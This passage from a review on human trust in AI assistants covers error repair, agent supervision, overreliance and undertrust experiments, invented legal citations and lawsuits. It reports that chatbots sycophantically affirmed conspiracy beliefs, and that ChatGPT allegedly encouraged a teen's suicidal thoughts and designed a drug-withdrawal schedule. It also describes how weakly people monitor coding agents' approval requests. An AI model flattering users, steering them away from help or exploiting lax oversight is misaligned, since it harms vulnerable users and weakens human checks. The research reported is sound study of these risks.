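People therefore have the best chance of learning how far to trust an assistant when they use it for everyday practical tasks. They have less chance when they ask about money, health or relationships, where bad advice can do more harm. Users may also carry the confidence they gained on practical tasks over to these subjects.

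Feedback can mislead users even when some of it is clear, because some errors never come to light. Suppose an assistant answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and only 5 of its 20 errors cause visible trouble. A user who assumes the other 95 answers were right will estimate its accuracy at 95 per cent. More experience of the same kind will make her more confident in this wrong estimate.

### Winning back trust after an error

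After a user notices an error, an assistant can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or correct the mistake. Most research on these repairs concerns robots, and a review cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025) found mixed results. Combining an apology with an explanation seems to be among the better options, according to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026). But in research described in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises worked less well as failures accumulated, and a robot lost more trust after breaking a promise than after simpler repairs.

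*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users also generally prefer an apology that explains the error, but they disagree about what kind of apology suits an invented fact. An explanation is more useful than "I'm sorry" only if it is true, and a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake may be no more reliable than its original answer.

Trust also depends on who corrects the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a sociable chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr Kerry or Drew itself corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs by about the same amount. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.76 when the web page did and 4.79 when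 Dr Kerry did.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. But the experiment had no comparison group in which the chatbot made no errors, so it shows only that self-correction reduces trust less than correction by someone else does. Some participants took the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said it had reinforced their trust in the chatbot's accuracy. Correcting one mistake doesn't show that a chatbot is accurate, though, because it may have missed others. The researchers also scripted the correction, whereas a real assistant would first have to detect its own error.

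Performing better restores trust more effectively than apologising. Sen and Lee cite research in which a robot that had visibly improved earned more trust than it had at the start, whereas nothing a robot said fully restored trust after repeated failures. In Guo's (2026) master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, people built block structures with guidance from either a person or a humanlike robot. The guide made a mistake in the second round, then apologised, explained and promised to do better, and the third round went well. Trust in the robot returned to its original level, but trust in the human guide, which had started higher, fell further and did not fully recover.

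Guo had expected people to react more harshly to the robot's mistake. They may have expected less of the robot and so been less disappointed. The apology and the successful third round came together, so the experiment cannot show which restored trust.

### Weeks and months of use

Bonnie Muir, who studied trust in automated machines, proposed that trust grows step by step as a machine proves competent and falls when the machine fails. Beacock and colleagues doubt that this describes chatbot users, because the users they interviewed kept using chatbots after serious errors. Jones and colleagues found that trust starts high, which also fits Muir's theory poorly.

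People's opinions of AI assistants often improve with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. Perceived reliability also rose across the three surveys in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Neither trend shows that the assistants deserved the higher opinion. Users may have learned to ask better questions, or they may have missed errors and counted those answers as successes.

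Programming gives users more chances to find out when an assistant is wrong, because faulty code often fails to run. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked students learning to use such an assistant. After they first tried it, trust rose for 49 per cent of them and fell for 17 per cent. After extended use, it rose for 39 per cent and fell for 37 per cent. Longer experience seems to have divided the students over how far to trust the assistant.

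People can also come to trust a system more while learning its faults. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes logistics professionals whose trust in an AI system grew even though they recognised its imperfections. This can be sensible, since someone who knows where a system fails can rely on it more safely elsewhere. The same paper cites research in which chess players' improvement depended on how they used the AI's feedback.

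### Supervising assistants that act

Many assistants now work as agents, taking actions such as editing files or sending messages as well as giving advice. Their users have to decide how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

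Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. *SWE-chat* (2026), which also studied real programming sessions, found that the interruption rate stayed stable over time, at 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Neither figure shows whether people interrupted at the right moments.

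Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people supervising a coding agent catch its mistakes. They gave 36 people six programming tasks and an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty in ways that automatic checks missed. Participants caught and fixed 28 per cent of these hidden faults in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they caught and fixed 51 per cent in the next three. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, and those who missed a fault were usually confident that their code was right.

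Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These samples are too small to show how quickly vigilance fades.

Skill at the task helped more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, suggests the same. Each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions by the agent, and each from a novice led to 5. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success in 15 per cent of cases and novices in 4 per cent. An AI model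 judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so people whose sessions went well may have looked more expert than they were.

People who repeatedly approve requests can also learn to stop checking them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, most of which are probably harmless. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6 per cent of them refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

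Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with its own automated check, and the testers were not risking their own work. The decline during a session still makes sense, because each harmless request is evidence that the next will be harmless too. Now that the automated check is the default, letting the agent act without approval is a weaker sign of how much a user trusts it.

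Developers could still learn from mistakes they had approved if they reviewed what the agent had done. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding, and only 20 per cent kept logs of the agents' actions or audited them.

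## What happens when trust outruns reliability?

Overtrust does harm when people act on it, and the harm depends on what they wrongly trusted. The woman who takes warfarin might trust a chatbot's facts about medicines. She might also trust its judgement that her headache is ordinary, although a sudden, severe headache in someone on a blood thinner can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. If she believes the chatbot cares about her, she may tell it things she keeps from her doctor, or stop asking other people for help. A chatbot can be accurate about drug interactions and still misjudge her situation, and it can get both right without caring about her.

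### Accepting wrong answers

Saying "I don't know" protects people from acting on guesses, but people rarely say it when a chatbot offers them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that few people would have described online, so the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. Only some participants could see its answers.

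The table shows the results for people with no money at stake. The first two experiments did not report accuracy.

| Form of AI advice | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Live answers on request** | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| **Recorded answers on request** | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| **Recorded answers, with confidence ratings** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
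| **Recorded answers, without confidence ratings** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Answers shown automatically** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Overall, accuracy fell from 27.5 per cent without AI to 9.2 per cent with it. People with access to AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some of them must have abandoned answers they would have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

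Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only when they were more than 50 per cent sure. When AI was available, participants with these incentives consulted it slightly less often than those with no money at stake and got more answers right, but they still rarely declined. In the experiment with confidence ratings, they got 17 per cent of the questions right and about 81 per cent wrong, and declined 2 per cent. At those rates, a participant would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for someone without AI.

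Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that. Newer models that the researchers checked, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to such models could reasonably expect good advice. The experiments show how damaging it is to accept whatever the AI offers when it is wrong, but not that people were foolish to expect it to be right.

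Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator to do a sum. In three experiments, 1,372 participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

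In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and to state the tempting wrong answer confidently for others. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

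The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the damage than the figure of about 80 per cent. People opened the chatbot for only about half of the puzzles, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. Some of them would also have given the tempting wrong answer without help, since people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

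In Shaw and Nave's study, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This is some of the most direct evidence that trust and overreliance go together. But they measured trust after the puzzles, so relying heavily on the chatbot may have led people to rate their trust in it higher.

Money and feedback made people more careful. In the third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent for other participants. But they also did much better on a puzzle they solved without AI, getting it right 64.2 per cent of the time. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, their accuracy was 45.5 per cent, so bad advice still seems to have lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points,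 compared with about 12 points for participants without money or feedback. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but it suggests that greater care did not cancel the effect of bad advice.

It is unclear whether humanlike design contributes to cognitive surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of humanlike AI, notes that Shaw and Nave did not test this. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that humanlike design isn't necessary, because their participants saw only brief answers from an AI model whose name they never learned.

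Researchers who study pilots and other machine operators have long described a similar problem, automation bias, in which people let an automated aid replace their own checking. They distinguish errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. The woman on warfarin would make an error of commission if she ignored the leaflet's warning because a chatbot told her that ibuprofen was safe. She would make an error of omission if she gave the chatbot a list of her medicines, it failed to mention a dangerous combination, and she assumed there was none. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission, much as payment did in their own experiments.

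### From planted errors to real harm

Experiments that plant errors in an assistant's answers measure susceptibility, or how people respond when an answer is wrong. How often people are harmed also depends on how often assistants are wrong and how harmful the wrong answers are. Suppose users follow 80 per cent of an assistant's wrong answers. If 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, users will follow 16 of those. If only 2 are wrong, they will follow 1.6 on average, even though they are just as susceptible.

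People can be very susceptible to errors and still benefit from an assistant. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a right chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.3. If the chatbot is right on a proportion *p* of the puzzles, the average change in accuracy is:

average change = 25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*)

The result is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.36. In the experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for questions about medicines.

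### Invented court cases

Court records show the consequences of relying on wrong answers outside the laboratory. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) quotes Castel's comment that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which appeals courts have since repeated to other lawyers.

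Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since 2025. He had found 2,334 by November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. People with professional training in checking sources therefore don't always check them.

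The number of cases has been falling:

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

At the same pace, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases. Some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet, so the real drop could be smaller than it appears. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, though lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others punished.

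He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". That view is reasonable given how many people now use AI for legal work. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96 per cent of law students and graduates with summer jobs at law firms said they used AI at work. But nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the number of cases.

The count also leaves out errors that courts did not notice. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. If a judge overlooked an invented case, or a lawyer withdrew it before a ruling, the database would probably not include the error.

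Invented cases are also among the easiest errors to detect, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. These mistakes can look like ordinary legal writing, so a client could lose a case because of one and never learn that AI was involved. The fall in invented citations is good evidence that one kind of error has become less common, but weak evidence that these others have.

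### Misjudging the user's situation

A chatbot with extensive medical knowledge can still give bad advice if it misinterprets what the person asking means. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do if they faced each problem at home. Participants chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each problem, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

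Some participants consulted one of three AI models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| **The model working alone from the full description** | 91–99% |
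| **The model's conversation with a participant** | 66–73% |
| **The participant's final answer** | Below 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who did not, and about as likely to choose the right course of action. Across all the groups, 43 per cent of the choices of action were correct, compared with an average of 56.3 per cent for the models alone.

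Some of the loss occurred because participants did not give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the story, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. A good doctor would ask about what was missing. Someone who assumes that a chatbot will do the same is trusting its judgement of her situation, and she may not realise that its confident reply fits different symptoms from hers.

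Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Overtrust explains only part of these results. Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it, which is closer to underreliance. They seem to have struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0 per cent were correct, and participants' own lists were only slightly better, at 38.7 per cent. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A more cautious participant apparently withheld some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against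 it.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but better exam results would not prove that they are. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20 per cent of the participants using it gave the right answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people and predicted their results poorly.

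In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her death. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), the complaint says that she reduced her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule, which they compare to practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. No court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death. If it did, general knowledge of how to reduce a dose gradually would not have been enough, because the first decision was whether she should stop at all, and that depended heavily on her circumstances.

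Personal conflicts create a similar problem, because a chatbot usually gets only one side of the story. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations and summarised the patterns in them. The study looked for signs that a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

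When a conversation risked giving a user false beliefs, they were most often about what another person thought or felt. Claude sometimes labelled people it knew only through the user's account, for example by agreeing that a partner was clearly a narcissist. More often it endorsed what the user already believed, a form of sycophancy. In one group of conversations, each at least 30 exchanges long, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was the target of a conspiracy.

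Other users let Claude decide what they should say to people close to them. In some conversations it wrote 50 to 100 or more romantic messages, with advice on which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Users seemed to send many of these messages with little or no change. Some later regretted sending messages Claude drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The messages may have been well worded, but they did not express what these users felt.

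### Believing that an assistant cares

People who believe an assistant is on their side may become emotionally dependent on it. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for attachment and dependence on four-level scales. A user with severe attachment might tell the chatbot, "I don't know who I am without you", while one with severe dependence cannot get through the day without it. Some users also treated Claude as an authority over them, calling it "Master" or "guru" and asking its permission for everyday decisions.

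Sharma and colleagues do not count attachment to a chatbot as harm in itself. But users who were more attached to the chatbot, or who treated it as an authority, more often showed signs of having adopted false beliefs or done something they regretted because of a risky conversation. These are correlations, and a lonely person in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached to a chatbot and to make decisions they later regret.

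People who believe an assistant cares can also tell it too much. The survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues found a strong link between trust and users' confidence about privacy, but that confidence can be misplaced. Conversations between clients and their lawyers are normally privileged, so a court cannot force either to reveal what they discussed. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. Someone who describes his legal troubles to a chatbot as frankly as he would to a lawyer may therefore be creating evidence for the other side, even if every answer he gets is correct.

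The best-known legal case about emotional reliance on a chatbot concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents how he felt. If the last allegation is true, the chatbot steered him away from people who could have helped him.

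The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their claim that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improvements it hoped to make to its safeguards, including easier access to emergency services, but such plans are not an admission that weaknesses in the safeguards caused a death.

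These claims remain allegations. In February 2026, a California court brought twelve cases against OpenAI together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, says in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact across the cases. That finding is a reason to handle the cases together and does not decide who is right.

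The cases have moved slowly since then. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* says the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### How common is serious harm?

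The study by Sharma and colleagues offers some of the best available figures, because it began with a random sample of conversations rather than with people who had come to harm:

| What the AI model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| **Severe risk of giving the user false beliefs** | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| **Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs** | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
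| **Signs that the user had acted against their own values** | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| **Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis** | About 0.3% (1 in 300) |

The second row also includes conversations with only moderate risk, so the first two rows do not show that most severe risks led to false beliefs. "Severe" is also a broad category that covers invented information as well as confirmation of delusions.

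Risk depended strongly on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three harms, as did about 5 per cent of those about health. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

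Even a small percentage can amount to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of giving someone false beliefs. They also found that, among conversations users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They are unsure why, since the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

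The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a probable lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. This is a good point, but mistakes by the AI model that rated the conversations could make the figures too high or too low. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level can still turn a moderate case into a severe one. The model rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as severe risks to belief. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in every 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms.

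We also can't tell from a rate per conversation how many people are at risk. Imagine 1,000 users who each have 1,000 conversations in a year, or about three a day. At the rate in the table, about 760 of these million conversations would carry a severe risk of giving the user false beliefs. If those conversations were spread at random, about 530 people would have at least one. If a few people in crisis accounted for nearly all of them, most users would have none, but those few would face the risk repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so we can't tell from their data which of these is closer to the truth.

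Lawsuits are even weaker evidence of how common harm is. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen new complaints against the company in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The eight states coordinated their complaints, which share long identical passages, so they are not independent evidence. Whether people sue also depends on more than the severity of the harm, including whether they know what was in the conversations and can find a lawyer.

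A death after long conversations with a chatbot does not show that the chatbot contributed to it. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and some of them would die by suicide in any year even if it had no effect on anyone. Conversation records may show what the chatbot wrote to one person, but not what that person would have done without it. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would have to compare people who confide in chatbots with similar people who do not. They would also have to count people who sought help because a chatbot urged them to, and who have no reason to appear in court records.

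## When do people trust too little?

Undertrust harms people when they reject advice that would have helped them, as when the woman on warfarin dismisses a chatbot's correct warning against ibuprofen and takes it anyway. These cases are hard to count because people rarely record good advice they ignored and have nobody to sue over it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know which advice was right.

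### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

The best-known experiments predate modern chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read facts about past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked in the class.

Some participants made 15 practice forecasts about students and saw how far off their own forecasts and a statistical model's were. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

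In the first study's practice round, the model did better than the participants but still missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with their 27. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, generally even when they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

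Participants who chose their own forecasts over the model's usually earned less as a result. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for participants' own. In another task, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it.

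Dietvorst and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion". Participants were right to lower their opinion of a model that missed by 23 percentiles. But the model was still better than they were, and their pay depended on that comparison.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. They moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people. Similar gaps appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result for attraction. On average, the researchers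 expected people to prefer human advice.

The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88 per cent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

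People can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm based its advice on guesses from 314 people, which made it much more reliable than any one person's guess. Participants should have adopted its answer almost completely, but they moved their own estimates only 34 per cent of the way towards it.

On average, people now seem less averse to AI than they used to be. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was strongest for robots. In the most recent years it was close to zero, especially when people judged competence.

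People's preference for AI over humans depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies. People preferred AI only if they considered it more capable than a human and thought the task did not require personal treatment. For example, they were happy for it to forecast a product's sales but reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer. Making a medical assistant more accurate might therefore not persuade patients who want someone to consider their particular case.

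### What people lose by overriding correct advice

Experts have more knowledge for catching an assistant's mistakes, but they may also be too quick to dismiss its advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The comparison covered only three events, and the professionals might have done better on others.

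*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with a language model. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave its own verdict, and the examples were chosen so that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The tutors rejected more of its wrong verdicts than the online participants did, but also more of its correct ones. Without AI, the tutors did no better than the online participants, so they had little reason to prefer their own judgement. However, the "correct" verdicts came from two senior tutors and a researcher, who sometimes disagreed with one another, so some of the tutors' errors may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

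Doctors also lose accuracy when they override correct AI answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. The physician rejected the assistant's correction in 61 of the 171 cases where the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right.

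An earlier trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model while they worked through written cases. The table compares people, assistants and the two together in these three studies:

| Study | Person alone | Assistant alone | Person with assistant | Shortfall against assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
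| **Chen and colleagues, tutors** | 69.6% | 80% | 71.6% | 8.4 points |
| **Chen and colleagues, online participants** | 71.4% | 80% | 75.5% | 4.5 points |
| **Chanda and colleagues, physicians** | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 4.9 points |
| **2024 trial, doctors** | 74% | About 90% | 76% | About 14 points |

Overreliance cannot explain the shortfall in the first three rows, because a person who follows a wrong answer does no worse than the assistant that gave it. People fell short because they rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

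The 2024 trial is harder to interpret because the doctors decided what to ask the model. Some may have asked too little or described the case incompletely, which would be poor use of the assistant but not necessarily undertrust. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources. Doctors and AI together did not reliably beat AI alone in either trial.

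Ordinary buyers can lose even more accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials. They were right about 64 per cent of the time, 11 points less than if they had always accepted the advice.

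People may also reject an assistant's correct answer because another assistant agrees with their wrong one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. When one system confirmed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Teams that were good at answering questions were no better at using AI than other teams.

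### Marking answers down because AI wrote them

People often rate the same work lower when they think AI produced it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also cites a study in which 565 people judged identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labeled "AI-generated".

Labeling a reply as AI-written can cancel out the advantage of a better answer. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which AI replies generally seemed more supportive than human ones, but recipients felt less heard if they believed an AI had replied. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies made people feel equally heard.

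Some people avoid AI support that they would rate highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. They chose whether to get sympathy from a human or an AI, then received a real reply from that source. They chose humans more often but rated the AI replies higher, even when some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders. However, participants rated AI replies only when they had chosen AI, so the higher ratings may partly reflect who chose AI and when.

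Whether these people trusted AI too little depends on what they wanted. They may have missed the better reply if they only wanted comforting words, but anyone who wanted to know that another person cared had a good reason to choose the human, however well the chatbot wrote. A label is also useful evidence when readers cannot check an answer themselves, provided they know how reliable the labeled source is.

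Lower ratings do not always mean that people ignore the advice, as Landes and colleagues found with moral dilemmas. But reluctance to use AI for moral questions may still matter if it stops people from asking for advice at all.

### Judgements that go out of date

Users can trust a chatbot too little because their opinion of it is out of date. If a user correctly judges a chatbot to be unreliable and the company then makes it more reliable, her original level of trust becomes too low.

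The accuracy of AI models can change a lot within a year or two. Chanda and colleagues gave several models the same 437 questions based on published reports of skin disease. Without reference material, Mistral Large 2, from 2024, answered 55.1 per cent correctly, and GPT-5, from 2025, answered 77.1 per cent. Different companies made the two models, so age is not the only difference between them. GPT-5 is no longer current, so a judgement formed in 2024 may be even further out of date for today's best models.

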